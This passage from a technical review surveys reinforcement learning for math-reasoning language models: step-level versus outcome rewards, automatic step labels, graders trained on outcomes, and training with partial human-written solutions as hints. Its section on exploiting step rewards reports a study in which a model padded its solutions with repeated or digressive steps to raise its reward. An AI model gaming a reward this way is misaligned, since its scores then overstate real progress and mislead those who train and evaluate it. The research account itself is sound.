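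The 5.8-point lead over the outcome reward model also doesn't isolate the value of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with smaller models. They labelled the same solutions in three ways: step by step, with one verdict on the whole reasoning, and with a check of the final answer. Models trained on step labels were best at choosing correct solutions at every amount of data. Models trained on whole-reasoning verdicts came second, since those verdicts didn't reward right answers reached by wrong steps.

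Human labels would have been too expensive for this experiment, so the large process reward model supplied both the step labels and a single verdict on each solution's reasoning. That model was trained on human judgments, but no person read the new solutions. Because the same model produced both kinds of feedback, the advantage of step labels comes from providing more feedback per solution.

Lightman and colleagues also propose an explanation for DeepMind's near-tie. In their own data, a small number of step labels performs about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and a larger number of step labels performs better.

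In an early phase of the labelling, people came closer to guiding a search. They rated several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from one they had approved. If every candidate was bad, they could write the step themselves. About 85% of these solutions ended correctly, but many got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress, or needed constant human correction. OpenAI abandoned the procedure after about 40,000 labels. Because this was data collection and not an experiment, it doesn't show how many of the problems the model would have solved alone.

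The labels contain some information about progress, because the instructions reserved "positive" for steps that moved the solution forward and called correct but unhelpful steps "neutral". Counting neutral steps as good gave 78.2% on the main test, and counting them as bad gave 77.4%, so this information didn't help in choosing among finished solutions. It might matter more in deciding which unfinished solutions to continue.

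### Step labels from sampled completions

Labeling solution steps by sampling completions requires a known final answer but no human reader. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced this method and called the model that continues each solution the "completer". Many later projects adopted the method.

Take the sum of the first 20 odd numbers, which is 400, and a flawed solution to it. Eight completions from each step might give these results:

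| Step | Completions that reach 400 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The 20th odd number is 39. | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 2. The numbers form 10 pairs that each add up to 40. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 3. 10 × 40 = 500. | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4. The sum is 500. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The soft label is the share of completions that succeed. It drops sharply at step 3, where the mistake is. The hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds, so here it marks step 3 as correct because one completion corrected the mistake.

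The researchers compared hard labels with their own judgement on 160 steps from GSM8K. With four completions per step, 86% of the labels were right. More completions made hard labels less accurate, because they gave the completer more chances to recover from a bad step or reach the answer by luck. The labels were also clearly worse when the completer had not been trained on the same problems, which suggests they would be less reliable for new and difficult mathematics.

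They then used a scorer trained on such labels as the reward in reinforcement learning, and compared it with an outcome reward model:

| Model and test | Before | Outcome reward model | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

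The step rewards improved on the outcome reward model's results by 0.8 to 2.4 points. These gains are modest but consistent, and they required no human step labels. Outcome rewards might have done better with an exact check of the answer instead of a trained predictor.

*DeepSeekMath* tried the same contrast within GRPO. Suppose that a group has two rollouts of three steps each, and a scorer gives the steps of the first 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 and those of the second 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.65. Subtracting it and then adding up each step's score and all later ones, without the division by the standard deviation, gives these advantages:

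| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rollout | +0.75 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Second rollout | −0.75 | −1.00 | −0.55 |

If the outcome reward were 1 for the first rollout and 0 for the second, every token in the first would have an advantage of +0.5 and every token in the second −0.5. The step scores show that the second rollout's mistake is at step 2, but they still penalise its good opening because later scores count towards earlier steps. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) write that automatic step rewards had so far produced gains of only 1–2%, citing *DeepSeekMath*.

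### When no completion succeeds

Like estimated advantages, these labels are informative only where some completions succeed. On the 50-step problem, at 0.7 per step, that seldom happens until near the end. If every step so far is correct, the hard label should be 1, but with eight completions it rarely is:

| Correct steps so far | Chance that one completion succeeds | Chance of a correct hard label |
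|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.0005% |
| 30 | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 40 | 2.8% | 20% |
| 45 | 17% | 77% |

On hard problems, correct early steps would receive a 0, just as wrong steps would, so for most of the solution the labels are the same for good and bad steps. The labels may even do harm, because a scorer trained on them learns to give those correct early steps low scores.

Automatic labels therefore have the same limitation as outcome rewards, because they depend on the model sometimes reaching a correct answer. When it does, the labels can provide detailed guidance on individual steps. A person can judge an intermediate step without completing the solution, and so can a model that has learned to check reasoning directly.

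### Measuring progress with a different model

Setlur and colleagues argue that step rewards should be advantages, which they describe as progress, and that a model other than the one in training should supply them. They call this other model the prover. In the notation used earlier, a step receives

Q^π(s, a) + α × A^μ(s, a),

where π is the policy in training, μ is the prover, and α sets the weight of the progress reward. A trained model called a process advantage verifier predicts A^μ, so the prover doesn't have to complete every solution during training.

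The policy can't usefully act as its own prover. Its advantage is Q^π minus a number that doesn't depend on the step, so adding it to the reward only scales the average update.

A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can recover from bad steps as easily as it continues good ones. Suppose the policy succeeds 2% of the time after a good step and 0.5% after a poor one. A simple way to build a stronger prover is to let the policy make K attempts and keep the best:

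| Prover | Success after the good step | Success after the poor step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 points |
| Best of 32 attempts | 48% | 15% | 33 points |
| Best of 1,000 attempts | nearly 100% | 99.3% | 0.7 points |

The prover in the middle row separates the two steps best. Setlur and colleagues likewise found that moderate values of K worked better than K = 1 or very large values. They also found that a prover weaker than the policy can improve the policy, as long as the prover succeeds more often after good steps than after bad ones.

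The formula differs from potential-based shaping, in which the bonuses leave the average update unchanged because they credit each step with all the progress that follows it. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, so a promising step can become more likely even if the rest of the attempt goes wrong. This encourages the policy to try different openings.

The experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, the method raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome reward models and needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. Using the verifier to choose which partial solutions to continue gave accuracy more than 8% higher than using an outcome reward model to rank complete solutions. The trained models also solved some hard problems that the starting model failed to solve even with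 a very large number of samples.

That last result is the best evidence in these experiments that step rewards can help a model find solutions, and a machine supplied the rewards. But the prover still has to succeed sometimes. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 32 attempts give a 48% chance of at least one success. On the complete 50-step problem, where each attempt has a 1 in 50 million chance, 32 attempts still give less than a one in a million chance. For such a problem, the prover would have to be a different model with better coverage.

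### How models exploit step rewards

Step-level rewards give a model more ways to hack the reward than a final-answer reward does. If each valid step earns a reward, the model can collect more by adding valid but useless steps, such as restatements of the question.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, show both the appeal of step rewards and this kind of failure. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with only half a billion parameters, on GSM8K using GRPO. The step reward was the share of a model's steps whose results matched the intermediate calculations in the dataset's human-written solution. Three further runs mixed it with an outcome reward:

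| Weight of the step reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 63.73% |
| 90% | 61.10% |
| 50% | 57.40% |
| 10% | 49.30% |
| 0% (outcome reward only) | 53.75% |

Step rewards led by a large margin, ten points, but each figure comes from a single training run. The run with a 10% weight did worse than the one with no step reward. The researchers suspect that the two rewards conflicted, but chance variation between runs could also explain the result. If it does, the other differences are in doubt too.

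The results for reasoning quality differed from those for final answers. On 45 problems, only 22% of the solutions from the model trained with only step rewards were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome rewards and 56% for the untrained model. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that step rewards produce more valid steps. The step-reward solutions also differed from the human ones by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for outcome rewards, and some repeated steps or digressed before returning to the calculation.

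The form of the reward encourages such behaviour. A solution with two matching steps out of three earns 0.67, but repeating one of them raises the reward to 0.75 if the program counts the repetition. Palandye and colleagues penalised solutions more than one and a half times as long as the human one, which reduced the padding but did not prevent it. Mixing in a 10% outcome reward worked better, and 60% of solutions were well formed.

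People shaped this reward through the worked solutions, not by judging the model's attempts. The step-reward model also received more information than the final-answer model, because the program checked its work against every intermediate result, not just the last one. The study therefore can't separate the effect of denser scores from that of a more detailed answer key.

A search through many solutions also tends to find a trained scorer's mistakes. In the *Math-Shepherd* experiments, accuracy fell as 7-billion-parameter scorers chose from more candidates, but kept rising with 70-billion-parameter scorers. A scorer can fall behind the model it trains. Before reinforcement learning, Mistral-7B solved 37.3% of 500 MATH problems when the step scorer chose its answers, and 35.1% with a majority vote. Afterwards, it solved 41.1% with the scorer and 42.3% with the vote. The researchers concluded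 that their scorer was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model.

Outcome reward models have the same weakness. On the easiest MATH problems, Lightman and colleagues' outcome scorer became slightly less accurate at selecting solutions as the number of samples grew, because more samples included more wrong solutions that it scored highly. Their process scorer's accuracy did not decline. Training a scorer on human labels doesn't rule out such errors, though. In another of their examples, the process scorer gave a high score to a plausible argument that counted five ways of exchanging coloured balls where there were ten. An exact check of the final answer would have caught that mistake, which helps explain why DeepSeek preferred rules to trained scorers for R1-Zero.

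### Finding mistakes without step labels

By 2026, models could learn to locate wrong steps from outcome labels alone. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a grader instead of a solver. The grader reads a finished solution, reasons about it, labels every step, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The step labels receive no direct reward, but checking the steps helps the grader predict whether the answer is right, so training reinforces step checking.

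The researchers tested graders on ProcessBench, a benchmark that asks for the first wrong step in a solution, or for confirmation that there is none. They also report scores for two older scorers that started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but learned from different labels. All figures are F1 scores, which combine performance on flawed and flawless solutions:

| Grader | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | OmniMath | Average |
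|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, labels from completions | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, human labels (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before grader training | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after outcome-only training | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |

The first two rows are the most direct comparison of human and automatic step labels here. The two kinds of labels perform similarly on school problems, but human labels do far better on the olympiad-level problems in the last two sets. One would expect this if completions become unreliable when the completer rarely succeeds. A completion can also reach the right answer from a wrong step, so its success doesn't show that the step was valid.

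The last row again weakens the case for human labels. After training on 3,200 solutions marked only as right or wrong, a newer and smaller model became much better at finding mistakes than the scorer trained on PRM800K. The newer model had the advantage of reasoning before grading, and it was already slightly ahead before this training. The improvement also depended on reasoning. In a related model that had to give its labels without reasoning first, the same training raised the score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

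Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on what the grader's reasoning must contain:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

Here D is the true verdict on the solution, R is the information the grader has before it reasons, P_e is the grader's error rate, and Y is the list of true step labels. H measures uncertainty in bits, and H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty of an event with probability P_e. If both verdicts are equally likely at the start, the grader errs 10% of the time, and the step labels fully determine the verdict, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits.

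This supports the idea but doesn't explain the results. A verdict of right or wrong contains at most one bit of information, so the bound can't exceed that. Locating a mistake among ten equally likely steps takes about 3.3 bits. The evidence that the graders can locate mistakes comes from experiments.

Outcome-only training can also fail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became better at predicting the verdict, but its ability to identify which step was wrong rose and then declined, apparently because it had learned a shortcut. A version already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both. Outcome-only training thus seems to strengthen a model's existing habit of checking steps.

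The trained Qwen3 grader was better at finding mistakes but only slightly better at choosing solutions. When it picked one of eight solutions, it was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the untrained version and 67.8% for a majority vote. The experiment did not use the grader's step labels to train a solver, so it does not show whether those labels would help a solver explore.

### Denser scores or human judgement

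The clearest gains in reinforcement learning came from scoring individual steps instead of only the final answer. *Math-Shepherd* and *Rewarding Progress* derived step rewards from sampled completions and known answers, without human step labels, and both outperformed outcome reward models. In DeepMind's experiment, people labeled the steps, but training on their labels was no better than training against an outcome reward model.

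Human judgement helped most clearly in finding mistakes on hard problems, where labels from completions performed badly. It also contributed to OpenAI's lead in choosing solutions, although the controlled experiment suggests that the density of the feedback explains part of that lead. *Math-Shepherd* instead reports that automatic labels beat PRM800K's human labels at choosing solutions to MATH problems. But its dataset was four times as large, and its labels came from models like the ones tested, whereas people labelled GPT-4's output for PRM800K. The researchers consider the comparison unsettled.

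Even where human labels are better, people don't have to read every attempt. OpenAI trained a large scorer on one set of human labels, and it could then label new solutions for smaller models by itself. People therefore need to provide labels only once, as long as the scorer can still grade accurately as the models improve.

Human step labels should matter most for exploration on problems that the model almost never solves, because completions then give no information but a person might still recognise a good step. None of these experiments trained a solver on human step labels for such problems. DeepMind's experiment used the closest method, but on problems that the model could often solve already.

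## Experiments that guide training with human-written solutions

Contests and textbooks often publish solutions to hard problems. Researchers can train a model to imitate these solutions, or they can show it the beginning of one as a hint and let it work out the rest. Experiments from 2026 compared these two methods with each other and with training without solutions.

### A training run with no reward

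Verma's (2026) guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. The base model could not do the task at all, so the updates had nothing to reinforce. The reward began to rise after Verma switched to an easier task and gradually increased the difficulty. Nobody had to supply a solution or judge a step, but a person had to notice the problem and choose the new task.

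A reward of zero can have other causes. In another of Verma's runs, on a number puzzle, every attempt hit a 256-token limit before reaching an answer, and raising the limit to 1,024 fixed the problem. In a third run, a model with 32 billion parameters received zero reward on about 70% of its training steps. Verma nearly stopped the run, but the model was learning steadily, with an average reward of 0.48 on the remaining steps. Before concluding that a model needs hints, researchers have to rule out that it only needs longer answers or more attempts.

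### Problems that a small model almost never solves

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) chose training problems for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, from three collections of mathematical problems. They counted a problem as hard only if the model failed all 128 attempts, each up to 32,000 tokens long.

Qu and colleagues found that the untrained model could still solve some of these problems, succeeding in 0.57% of single attempts on the hard set. A problem with that success rate has a 48% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, so the set probably includes many problems that the model solves once in a few hundred tries. Training used eight rollouts per problem, and at this average success rate, at most 4.5% of these groups of eight would contain a correct solution.

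Qu and colleagues tried several ways to make the model explore more without showing it any solutions. One was a bonus for higher entropy, which made the model's choice of tokens more varied, but the model solved hardly any more problems than with ordinary training. Its entropy grew out of control early in the run, and it never recovered.

Qu and colleagues also loosened GRPO's cap on how far one update can raise a token's probability. With a common setting of 20%, an update stops raising a token's probability once it has gone from, say, 0.1% to 0.12%. A rare correct solution contains many improbable tokens, so a looser cap should help the model learn more from it. But entropy rose again, and the model solved no more problems than with the bonus. They explain that one or a few updates are too few to teach the model the rare solution but enough to weaken its confidence in the tokens it used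 to prefer, so its later attempts become more random.

A third remedy rewarded the model for pass@k instead of the success of single attempts. In this method, each correct attempt in a group of n receives a reward of k/n. A wrong attempt receives

(k/n) × the probability that k − 1 of the other attempts, chosen at random, include a correct one.

Suppose that one of eight attempts is correct:

| k | Reward for the correct attempt | Reward for each wrong attempt |
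|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

As k grows, wrong attempts earn a larger share of the reward, which keeps the model from settling on a single approach too early. But a lone success also stands out less, and at k = 8 it doesn't stand out at all. If all eight attempts fail, every reward is zero for any k. In the experiments, larger k lowered both the average reward and the number of hard problems solved.

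### When easy problems get in the way

Verma's remedy was to start with easier tasks, and a theorem by Ran-Milo and colleagues showed how easier versions of a problem can teach a model to solve the hard version. Qu and colleagues tested a looser form of this idea by mixing 256 hard problems with 256 easier ones that the base model solved about 30% of the time. The model at first improved faster on the hard problems than a model trained on them alone, but then levelled off at a lower level of performance. It did worse still when the easier problems were ones the base model solved about 60% of the time.

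To see why, they trained the model on just two problems, one easy and one hard. On the hard problem alone, the model got no reward until a lucky success, then learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem slowed its progress on the hard one considerably. They also tried an easy problem worded much like the hard one. The paper reports this result inconsistently. According to the text, the model learned slightly faster than on the hard problem alone, but according to a figure caption, learning took many more steps. The two easy problems were about equally difficult for the base model, so difficulty doesn't explain why the unrelated one did more harm.

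Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, which Tom Schaul and colleagues described in 2019. Reinforcement learning tends to improve a model on tasks where it already gets rewards and to hinder it on tasks where it gets none. At a 30% success rate, about 94% of groups of eight attempts include both correct and wrong ones and so contribute to the update, compared with at most 4.5% for the hard problems. Because all problems share the same parameters, the frequent updates from easy problems can make the rare solutions to hard ones even less likely.

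This doesn't contradict Ran-Milo and colleagues, because their easy problems used the same rule as the hard ones. Training on an easy triangle problem may shift a model's parameters toward solving that problem without helping it solve a hard inequality. Someone or something must therefore choose the right easy problems for a curriculum. However, two problems are too few to show how common the effect is in large training sets.

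### Starting from part of a solution

The name POPE stands for privileged on-policy exploration. "Privileged" means that the model sees the extra information only during training, and "on-policy" means that it learns from its own current attempts. The method has four steps:

1. Collect a written solution to each hard problem.
2. Cut the solution off at several evenly spaced points, and find the shortest beginning from which the base model succeeds at least once. If no beginning works, use a random one that covers less than a quarter of the solution.
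3. Make a second version of the problem that includes this beginning and an instruction to study it and complete the solution.
4. Train on equal numbers of original and guided problems, with ordinary outcome rewards.

The beginning of the solution is part of the prompt, so the updates train the model only on what it writes afterwards.

One of the problems asks for the smallest λ, given n ≥ 4k, such that every list of positive numbers a_1, …, a_n satisfies

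Σ a_i / √(a_i² + a_{i+1}² + … + a_{i+k}²) ≤ λ,

where the list starts again from a_1 after a_n. The hint names the sum, proposes to look for a lower bound on λ, and suggests the numbers 1, x, x², x³ and so on for a small x. It stops there. From that point the model can work out that the first n − k terms approach 1 and the last k approach 0, so λ must be at least n − k. The hint thus supplies the choice of numbers, which is the kind of idea that a model may almost never generate.

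In this method, people have to write each solution only once. They do not judge the model's attempts, so their help is not human feedback in the narrow sense.

### Results on hard problems and competitions

Qu and colleagues tested every trained model without hints. The hard problems in the table are the ones from training, while the AIME and HMMT (Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament) problems come from the 2025 competitions:

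| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easy, with hints | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
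| Hard and 1,000 easy, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Outcome rewards alone raised pass@16 on the hard set from 7.4% to 32.9%, even though the model had previously failed these problems in all 128 attempts. Adding hints raised it by almost 10 more points, or about 25 of the 256 problems. The hints therefore helped but were not necessary for progress, which supports the weak claim about guidance but not the strong one.

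The hints made the greatest difference when the training set also contained many easy problems. After training with 1,000 easy problems and no hints, the model solved the hard ones in 2.2% of single attempts. Adding hints during training raised this to 14%, nearly the rate it reached when it trained without easy problems. Laboratories usually train on such mixtures, so this may be the more important result in practice.

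Because the hard set was also the training set, a model could have memorised some of its answers. Hints would make memorisation easier because they help the model reach the correct answer more often. The competition results avoid this problem but are weaker. In the largest mixture, hints made almost no difference on the AIME and added 3.4 points on HMMT, about one problem in 30. They raised pass@16 on HMMT by more, from 60.1% to 70.4%. On the AIME, adding 1,000 easy problems helped far more than adding hints.

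### Why practice with hints carries over

It isn't obvious that practising with a hint should help a model when the hint is gone. In the earlier 50-step problem, a model gets each step right with probability 0.7. If a hint supplies the first 40 steps, the model completes the rest 2.8% of the time, often enough to learn from. If training then raises its accuracy on each of the last ten steps to 0.95, it succeeds 60% of the time from that point. Without the hint, it still gets through the first 40 steps only about once in 1.6 million attempts.

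Practice with hints could carry over to attempts without them if it improved the model's steps in general, including the first 40. Qu and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call stitching. A model that reasons at length restates the problem after a hint, checks the earlier steps and sometimes starts again. Its guided attempts therefore also pass through situations that it could reach by itself, and it learns how to finish from those too. Without the hint, it then only has to reach one of these situations and doesn't have to reproduce the hint word for word.

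They tested this with a new instruction to use the hint silently, without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any part of it. If stitching explains the benefit, this change should weaken the link between guided and unguided attempts. The model solved more problems with hints than it had under the original instruction, but fewer without them.

The two models also approached the inequality differently without a hint. The model trained with the original instruction tried to make each number much larger than the ones after it, which is the idea behind the hint's sequence, but it didn't find that sequence. The other model set all the numbers equal, which gives the much weaker bound n/√(k + 1), and didn't find a better one.

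This supports the stitching account, but a single example is weak evidence. Besides changing the overlap between attempts, the new instruction made the model write in an unusual way, without restating anything, and that habit might have hurt its unguided reasoning for reasons unrelated to the overlap.

### Why imitation did worse

Qu and colleagues also trained the model to imitate the written solutions. This lowered its AIME pass@1 from 48.1% to 33.9%. The resulting model solved 2.0% of the hard problems in a single attempt, compared with 13.6% when trained with outcome rewards alone.

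Their explanation is that published solutions don't resemble the model's own reasoning. A published solution presents a finished argument, while the model normally tries approaches, checks them and abandons some. Training on the solutions for a long time makes the model memorise them and lose the variety that exploration needs, but stopping early leaves it unable to write reliably in either style.

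In a second version, the model imitated the same solution beginnings that POPE used as hints, followed by its own successful completions. This did less damage. The model solved 5.1% of the hard problems in a single attempt and scored 38.1% on the AIME, where its pass@16 stayed at about 77%. The main difference from POPE is that this version trains the model to produce the human-written beginnings itself. It also uses a fixed set of completions, whereas POPE generates new ones throughout training. Later reinforcement learning didn't repair the damage because the model's attempts had become too similar.

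Imitation isn't always harmful. Uesato and colleagues used a model that predates long chains of reasoning and found that imitating human solutions to school problems worked about as well as final-answer training. Yue and colleagues found that imitating solutions from R1, a reasoning model, widened the range of problems a model could solve. Those solutions included R1's checks and changes of approach. How closely a solution resembles reasoning that the model can use may therefore matter more than whether it is correct or who wrote it.

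Guo and colleagues found a smaller gap between the methods when they trained models to use code and search tools. With a three-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning alone averaged 43.2% on ten benchmarks. Having the model imitate synthetic expert solutions before reinforcement learning raised the average to 44.2%, and having it continue from parts of those solutions raised it to 46.7%. Unlike POPE, their method also trains the model on the expert's part of an attempt. When the attempt fails, the method leaves that part out of the update so that the model doesn't learn to avoid good steps because of later mistakes.

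### Giving hints and taking them away

POPE uses the same hint for a problem throughout training. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the hint to the model's progress. It divides each reference solution, or rationale, into N parts of about equal length. The model gets no hints in its first pass through the training problems. After each pass, the hint grows by one part for any problem on which all the model's unguided attempts failed, and shrinks by one part where at least one succeeded.

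If the model solves a problem with probability p and makes K unguided attempts, the expected change in the number of parts is

2(1 − p)^K − 1.

With four attempts, this becomes negative once p exceeds about 16%, so hints tend to disappear well before the model solves a problem reliably.

Phan and colleagues also state when a hint is worth its cost. Suppose the model makes K attempts without a hint and K_g attempts with one, and succeeds with probability s on each guided attempt after the others have failed. The chance of at least one success is

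1 − (1 − p)^K × (1 − s)^K_g,

compared with 1 − (1 − p)^(K + K_g) if it makes all the attempts without a hint. The first number is larger exactly when s is greater than p. For example, if p is 0.5% and a hint raises it to 10%, four attempts of each kind contain a success 36% of the time, compared with 4% for eight unguided attempts.

The condition is almost self-evident, but it lets researchers measure a hint's value by how much it raises the model's success rate, regardless of who wrote it. By this measure, a clumsy suggestion that doubles the success rate is worth more than a mathematician's advice that the model can't use.

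In a simplified model of training, Phan and colleagues prove that the expected time to reach a given success rate grows at least in proportion to 1/p without hints, but only in proportion to log(1/p) with hints. For the 50-step problem, 1/p is 56 million and its natural logarithm is about 18. The proof assumes that a strong enough hint gives the model a fair chance of success however hard the problem is, and in practice it is difficult to know whether such a hint exists.

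The method also avoids imitating the reference solution directly. A guided attempt enters the training data only if it scores higher than every unguided attempt at the same problem. The model then learns to write that attempt from the original problem, without the hint. Because the model is imitating its own words, this avoids the clash of styles that Qu and colleagues describe.

A simulation with artificial problems shows why this filter matters. Each hard problem required four difficult choices, and the reference solutions were consistently wrong about three of the eight kinds of difficult choice:

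| Training method | Accuracy on new hard problems |
|---|---|
| Outcome rewards without hints | 0.0% |
| Outcome rewards and imitation of the reference | 12.8% |
| Full reference always visible in training | 1% (chance level) |
| Adjusted hints with the filter | 99.5% |

Without the filter, the adjusted hints did about as badly as imitation, because the model also learned from guided attempts that repeated the reference's mistakes. When the full reference was always visible, the model copied the final answer and learned nothing it could use without the reference. With the filter, an average of only 7.4 guided attempts per run entered the training data. These were enough because the same choices recurred in different problems, but such recurrence is less certain in real mathematics.

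Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on real problems. It averaged 26.8% on four mathematical benchmarks, compared with 19.7% for ordinary GRPO and 21.8% for the best competing method that used hints. The gain was large on MATH-500, from 44.0% to 55.2%, and smallest on the AIME, the hardest benchmark, from 4.3% to 5.1%. Older benchmarks such as MATH-500 are unreliable for Qwen models, which may have been trained on the questions. The method also worked on problems with pictures, where a two-billion-parameter model matched GRPO's result in about a third of the training steps.

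The hints may explain only part of the improvement. On the second try, the prompt also includes one of the model's earlier answers and that answer's score. In one example, the model has to count the ways to settle planets with 12 units of colonists, when each of five Earth-like planets takes two units and each of six Mars-like planets takes one. Its first answer is 110, because it counts one way to choose eight Mars-like planets out of six, which is impossible, and so includes ten invalid combinations. The hint only points out how many units each kind of planet takes, which the first attempt had already used correctly. The model then finds the right answer, 100, perhaps only because the score showed that its first answer was wrong.

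The rationales came from the training dataset. Phan and colleagues say their method can use rationales from people, datasets or models whose inner workings are hidden, but they don't compare these sources. The gains therefore show the value of reference solutions, but not of human ones in particular.

Withdrawing help also works outside mathematics. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an imperfect expert program and a learner take turns in 34 control tasks. Training adjusts the expert's share of the turns according to which is doing better, and applies a small penalty for using the expert. The expert's share falls to zero as the learner improves, so the expert's mistakes don't limit the final result.

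### Problems without a written solution

The main experiments with hints used small Qwen models, with at most seven billion parameters. Larger models may easily solve problems that these models can't, and it is unclear how much hints would help larger models on the problems they can't solve. Qu and colleagues also expect hints to fail on some harder problems, because a model can't build on the beginning of a solution if it lacks the necessary knowledge.

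These methods also need an existing solution to the problem. It can come from the model itself, as in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which takes hints from the base model's rare correct solutions. But an open problem in research mathematics has no known solution to take hints from. A person could still help by judging which of the model's unfinished attempts are worth continuing.

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, tested this kind of live feedback with robots. Their method, Human Guided Exploration, shows people two situations that the robot has reached and asks which is closer to the goal. More than a hundred people without special training took part through a website, answering at irregular times and sometimes wrongly. The method works in a loop:

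1. A model learns from the answers to estimate how far each situation is from the goal.
2. The program picks a situation that the robot has already reached, with probability proportional to exp(−α × estimated distance). A larger α means more trust in the estimate.
3. The robot returns to that situation and tries random actions from there.
4. The robot learns from everything it has done, treating each attempt as a correct example of how to reach the places it actually reached.

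People's answers affect only where the robot explores and play no part in the last step, so a wrong answer can waste time but can't teach the robot that a bad result is good. If people's judgements serve as the reward instead, the robot also learns to produce results they wrongly judge to be good. As Torne told MIT News, the robot "would take the reward function too seriously".

This separation answers part of Silver and Sutton's objection to human prejudgement. An expert who underrates a promising strategy would delay its discovery, but wouldn't prevent the system from learning that strategy once it succeeded. The method also uses human judgement during the search, which can make a first success more likely even when outcome rewards alone would provide no signal.

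Some of this could carry over to mathematics. A program can easily return to an unfinished proof, and a mathematician could compare two unfinished proofs. In a formal language, an attempt that proves a different theorem than intended is still a valid proof, so the system could learn from it in the same way as the robot, although a wrong numerical answer has no such obvious use.

But comparing unfinished proofs is much harder than seeing which of two robot arms is closer to a block, so untrained volunteers probably would not help much. Bad guidance would also do more harm. A robot with useless guidance still explores from every situation it has reached, and Torne and colleagues expect it to learn its task eventually. On the 50-step problem, a language model with useless guidance could again need tens of millions of attempts.

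## Experiments that replace human guidance with machine-made guidance

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, a program or another model could help in place of a person by writing easier problems, giving credit for partial progress or suggesting what to try. People still do much of this work. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) note in *LILO* how much human effort goes into producing training problems of a suitable difficulty.

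### Problems that a model writes for itself

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, asked whether a model can write exercises that prepare it for problems it can't solve. They collected competition problems on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, failed all 128 attempts, and set half of them aside for testing. Their method, SOAR, uses two copies of this model, a teacher and a student:

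1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 problems, each problem with an answer.
2. For every set, four copies of the student train on it for ten updates.
3. Each copy tries 64 of the hard problems. The set's reward is the average gain in accuracy over the student before this training.
4. An update makes the teacher more likely to write problems like those in the most useful sets, and the student returns to its earlier state.

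When the average gain over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, a trained student becomes the new starting point. The teacher has no access to the hard problems and learns only from the rewards.

To measure the value of the teacher's problems, the researchers trained new students on them together with the hard problems. They tested these students on the problems set aside from MATH and from HARP, another collection of competition problems:

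| Training problems | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@32 | HARP, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.3% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard | 0.5% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Hard, with four times as many attempts | 1.4% | 12.4% | – |
| Hard, plus problems from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 1.0% | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Hard, plus SOAR's problems | 1.7% | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Hard, plus 128 human-written MATH problems | 2.1% | 21.8% | 11.9% |
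| Hard, plus 6,750 human-written MATH problems | 2.7% | 22.0% | 16.2% |

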